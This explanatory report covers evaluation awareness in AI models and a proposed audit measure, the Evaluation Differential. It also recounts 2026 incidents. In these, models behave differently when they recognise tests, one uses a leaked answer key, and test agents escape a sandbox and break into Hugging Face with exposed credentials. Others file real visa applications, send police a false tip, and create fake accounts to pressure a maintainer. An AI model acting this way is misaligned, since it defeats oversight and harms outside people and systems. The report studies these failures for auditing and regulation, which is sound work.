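Researchers look for evaluation awareness in what a model writes and in its internal states. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, University of Oxford, 2026) collects published figures for both. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it might be in a test in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. Anthropic found signs of evaluation awareness in a model's internal states on about 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, in 16% of a test of destructive coding, and in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share.

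These percentages come from different tests, so the differences between them are not meaningful. But they suggest that counts of written suspicion, such as the 8.8% for GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, understate how often models suspect they are being tested.

Models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research, Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that a question was oddly specific and guessed which benchmark it came from. It then found the answer key online and used it, so its score on that question did not measure research skill.

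OpenAI and Apollo Research have stronger evidence because they experimentally changed how much models reasoned about being tested. They trained models not to scheme, meaning not to work covertly against their instructions. Covert behaviour fell, but the models also became more aware of their situation. Covert behaviour rose when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being in a test, and fell when they introduced such reasoning. At least part of the improvement therefore depended on the models recognising the test.

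### Measuring the gap

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose measuring the difference directly. For any behaviour, the Evaluation Differential is

ED = P_T − P_D,

where P_T is how often the behaviour occurs when a task looks like a test, and P_D is how often it occurs when the same task looks like ordinary use. For a harmful behaviour, a negative ED means that the model behaves worse in use than the test suggested. Each behaviour has its own ED, so a model could have a large gap for deception and none for coding skill.

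Behaviour in a test can differ from behaviour outside it even if the model never suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute found that a measure of flattery changed by 24 percentage points depending on whether users phrased their message as a question. A developer that tested only one phrasing would have a misleading result.

Suppose two developers each claim that their agent exceeds its permissions in no more than 6% of tasks. The rates in this example are invented.

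| | Tasks that look like a test | Tasks that look like ordinary work | ED | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 2% | 8% | −6 points | 5% |
| Agent B | 5% | 5% | 0 | 5% |

Agent A looks better on the test alone, but in ordinary work it breaks the 6% limit while Agent B stays within it. If a tester mixed equal numbers of both kinds of task and published only the average, the agents would look identical. More runs wouldn't help, because the average discards the information needed to tell them apart. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove the general point with a more extreme pair of models, one that scores 1 in tests and 0 outside them and one that scores 0.5 everywhere.

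A claim that a harmful behaviour stays at or below a limit τ fails in use when ED is less than P_T − τ. The claim fails for Agent A because its ED is −6 points, which is less than 2 − 6 = −4. With 1,000 tasks of each kind, the 95% interval for Agent A's rate in ordinary work would run from about 6.3% to 9.7%, entirely above the 6% limit. With 500 tasks of each kind, the interval would start at about 5.6%, so the developer could still argue that the claim might be true.

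### Narrowing the claim

When a model behaves differently outside the test, Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend that the developer keep the evidence but narrow the claim. How much of the claim remains depends on what kind of claim it was.

| Their label | Typical claim | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | "The model can find this kind of flaw" | The claim, for the conditions tested |
| Degraded | "The agent exceeds its permissions in 2% of tasks" | A range or a one-sided limit for ordinary use |
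| Inverted | "The agent exceeds its permissions in no more than 6% of tasks" | The test result only; the developer withdraws the claim about use |
| Undetermined | Any claim where nobody can estimate the gap | A weakened claim, with a note of what evidence is missing |

Agent A's developer might write, "The agent exceeded its permissions in 2% of simulated tasks and 8% of tasks resembling ordinary work. We do not claim that the rate stays below 6% in use."

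An auditor would reach such a statement by following a procedure called TRACE. The auditor first writes down the claim, including any limit, and builds two versions of each task. People who don't know which version is which then try to tell them apart. The auditor runs the same model on both versions and removes suspected giveaways one at a time to see which removals change its behaviour. The final report puts the original claim and the narrowed one side by side. Most of this needs only a paying customer's access, though reading the model's internal states requires the developer's help.

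The method is still a proposal, with no new measurements to support it. Vishwarupe and colleagues applied it to published cases, but often could only identify which evidence was missing. Anthropic's internal readings on the coding benchmark had no matching measurements of behaviour, so the researchers graded that claim undetermined. In the OpenAI and Apollo case, they could not tell whether scheming in real use would exceed an acceptable rate, because the public report gave no rate they could use. Without one, an auditor can measure the gap between behaviour in tests and in real use but can't judge whether it invalidates the claim.

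The hardest step is deciding what ordinary use looks like. Vishwarupe and colleagues warn that the audit could become "compliance theatre" if the developer alone decides, so they want independent auditors to be able to contest the choice. Some tasks, such as competitive benchmarks, exist only as tests, so there is no ordinary version to compare them with. Developers could also train a model to behave well around the test cues that auditors are known to check.

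An audit could check whether tested behaviour holds outside the test by comparing how a model handles the same tasks when they look like real work and when they are presented as a test. OpenAI has already done the first part by replaying its staff's coding tasks, which another model could barely tell from real work. The same tasks still need to be presented as a test.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

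In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it did not intend to release. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had switched off its production safeguards to see what the models could do. The models escaped their isolated environment through a flaw in an internal service that supplied software packages. They then used login credentials that other people had left exposed online and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test.

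The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its models were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious internal activity on 19 July, contacted Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July.

Agents had already compromised the package service in late June, and a security tool had raised an alert. Staff on call traced the activity to the hacking test but advised that it could continue. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded faster to some early signals.

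The test seems to have encouraged the behaviour. No model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside the package service. Agents that worked for longer were also more likely to join the board. A test of deference in which every task has an honest solution could easily miss this behaviour.

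### Anthropic's models and outside organisations

On 30 July Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the models' internet access to a misconfiguration in a test environment that another company ran. The models were deliberately run without their cyber safeguards, as at OpenAI.

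The fourth case, from January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic found the overlooked transcripts while compiling material for METR, which is investigating the incidents. Preparing for an outside review thus led Anthropic to correct the count before METR had published anything.

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models after the July disclosures and briefly paused its own.

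In October Anthropic disclosed incidents that look more like everyday office work. It had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to file 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. In another case, a model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

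The visa case resembles OpenAI's tests with office barriers, except that this time the way round led to a real government website.

### The British test of Claude Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident on 4 August. It had given Claude Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, again without cyber safeguards, and the model took unauthorised actions online. A follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), describes how the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute says no harm resulted.

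### What the developers had claimed

The incidents contradict fewer published claims than one might expect, mainly because developers had seldom made a tested claim about the behaviour in question.

| Earlier claim | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-5.6's hacking ability is "High", a level below "Critical" | GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face attack | Disputed |
| OpenAI: it keeps experimental tests under strict control, as California's complaint describes its assurances | Models escaped, and OpenAI took days to notice | Contradicted, if OpenAI gave that assurance |
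| OpenAI: a result showing that models leave outside infrastructure alone during this hacking test | OpenAI built a test for this only after the attack | Untested beforehand |
| Anthropic: Claude should follow its constitution | Models broke into real systems and submitted real forms | Aspirational, and not achieved |
| Anthropic: a search of its hacking tests found three cases | A fourth turned up in August | The count was incomplete |
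| Anthropic: Fable 5's cyber safeguards are very hard to break | The British institute tested the related Mythos 5 without such safeguards | Not tested by the incident |

The "High" rating comes closest to a formal claim about danger, and critics could not prove it wrong. The earlier argument was about whether the models had found flaws "of all severity levels". According to Nolan, a model can also reach "Critical" if, given only a general goal, it devises and carries out an entirely new attack strategy against a well-defended target. That description seems to fit the attack better. But someone would still have to decide whether the strategy was new and whether Hugging Face was well defended, and the research prototype, not GPT-5.6 Sol, carried out most of the attack.

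The visa applications bear less directly on the argument in Anthropic's August risk report that severe, pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Twenty incomplete forms are not severe or pervasive misalignment, so the claim stands. But one of the forms dated from May, and Anthropic found it only in late September. That delay is a reason to treat the company's not having noticed such misalignment as weaker evidence that there was none.

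OpenAI has since run preliminary experiments in which it gave models the system prompt and surrounding software that its coding customers use. It says that under these conditions, the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure during the hacking test could fall to less than 1% of its baseline. OpenAI also found that Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run the company checked.

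In effect, OpenAI measured a favourable Evaluation Differential: the model behaved worse in the stripped-down test than under conditions closer to a product. If the result holds, the July attack makes the danger to ordinary customers look greater than it is. But OpenAI chose both conditions, and the tasks were still hacking exercises. It also omits the baseline rate, which matters because one per cent of a 50% rate is one run in 200, while one per cent of a 5% rate is one in 2,000. Safeguards in the product also don't protect anyone from a model that the company runs internally without them.

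### Why incidents are hard to count

Most of these incidents can't be converted into rates because there is no count of the runs in which they could have happened. The relevant rate is among runs that gave the model a real way out, and Anthropic's published search totals don't include the number of such runs. Three cases in the roughly 141,000 transcripts that Anthropic first searched would be about one in 47,000, but if only a few hundred of those runs gave the model a real way out, the rate among them would be far higher.

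The British test is an exception. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 35%). But this rate comes from one scenario with the safeguards off, so it doesn't measure the chance that a customer's agent will attack someone.

Disclosure is also selective. Most of what the public knows came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and companies that search their records thoroughly tend to find more to disclose. The shortage of comparable reports from Google and Moonshot is therefore weak evidence that their models behave better. Some failures, as with medical devices, leave nobody in a position to report them. Even OpenAI's record may be incomplete. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) reports that outside researchers have identified further incidents allegedly involving agents linked to the company.

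The test settings also differed from ordinary use. Testers had removed safeguards, assigned hacking tasks and, at OpenAI, sometimes let models reason for much longer than its products allow. These conditions probably made bad behaviour more likely. The incidents are still relevant because developers run such tests routinely, and the organisations that the models attacked had not agreed to take part.

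### What investigators have asked for

Investigators can ask for records that outsiders lack. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, asking it to preserve 11 categories of material, including anything on earlier intrusions, safety procedures for tests, and staff complaints or recommendations about safeguards. They also demanded that OpenAI protect whistleblowers. The states would need to take a further step to obtain the records.

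The attorneys general also asked OpenAI to stop internal tests that prompt models to carry out advanced attacks until the company shows that it can run them in a controlled way. The demand is understandable after an escape, but OpenAI uses these tests to decide which safeguards a model needs, and a long pause would leave it with less evidence about its most capable systems.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The agency confirmed the investigation on 30 September but declined to say more, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026).

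On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long. Citing a person familiar with the matter, Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the agency wants material on security incidents and safeguards, along with the companies' marketing and privacy policies. It also plans to make executives testify.

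The request for marketing would let the FTC compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew. Merken and Scarcella explain that the agency can pursue a company for deceptive practices if the company conceals known dangers or makes inaccurate claims about its safeguards. The FTC used the same approach against Workado's accuracy claims. On the day the demands went out, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

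### Federal incident reporting

When Merken and Scarcella wrote in mid-September, no federal law generally required developers to disclose dangerous behaviour they found in testing. Listed companies had to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it mattered to investors, and state laws covered leaks of personal data. If a model broke its instructions without causing such an incident or leak, the developer could leave it unreported.

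The White House tried to change this on 9 October, after Anthropic told officials about the visa applications. Its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced that companies must immediately disclose incidents and repair any harm. The task force called the process "not optional" in its statement, which Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. But it cited no statute and set no penalty. It referred to a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, which may be a weaker basis for enforcement than a law.

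Days later, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design the reporting process. Three federal agencies then published voluntary guidance on incidents during training and testing. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without being told to, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's controls. The definition includes incidents that affect nobody outside the company, but excludes those caused mainly by an attacker's hidden instructions.

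This definition is much broader than the one in California's SB 53, under which loss of control is reportable only if someone dies or is injured. The June compromise of OpenAI's package service would probably have been reportable under the broader definition, and a report at that time would have reached officials before the attack on Hugging Face. The guidance also covers near-misses, and reports of them could eventually show how often controls nearly fail.

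Hoefer points out that candid reports are risky for the companies that write them, because a plaintiff or prosecutor could use their account of what engineers knew and when. Reports can also come late even if a rule requires immediate disclosure, because the company must first notice the incident. The false tip reached Philadelphia police in July, but Anthropic didn't detect it until late September and told the police in early October.

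### The Commission's planned investigations

The European Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026, though the decision may be delayed until January, according to Stanciuc's summary of a Bloomberg report. In October, the Commission asked about the summer's break-ins and whether they affected any organisations based in the EU.

The main legal obstacle is that the AI Act exempts research. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Legal experts have questioned that reading because the break-ins happened during tests. The exemption seems to fit OpenAI's unreleased prototype better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale when it took part in the attack.
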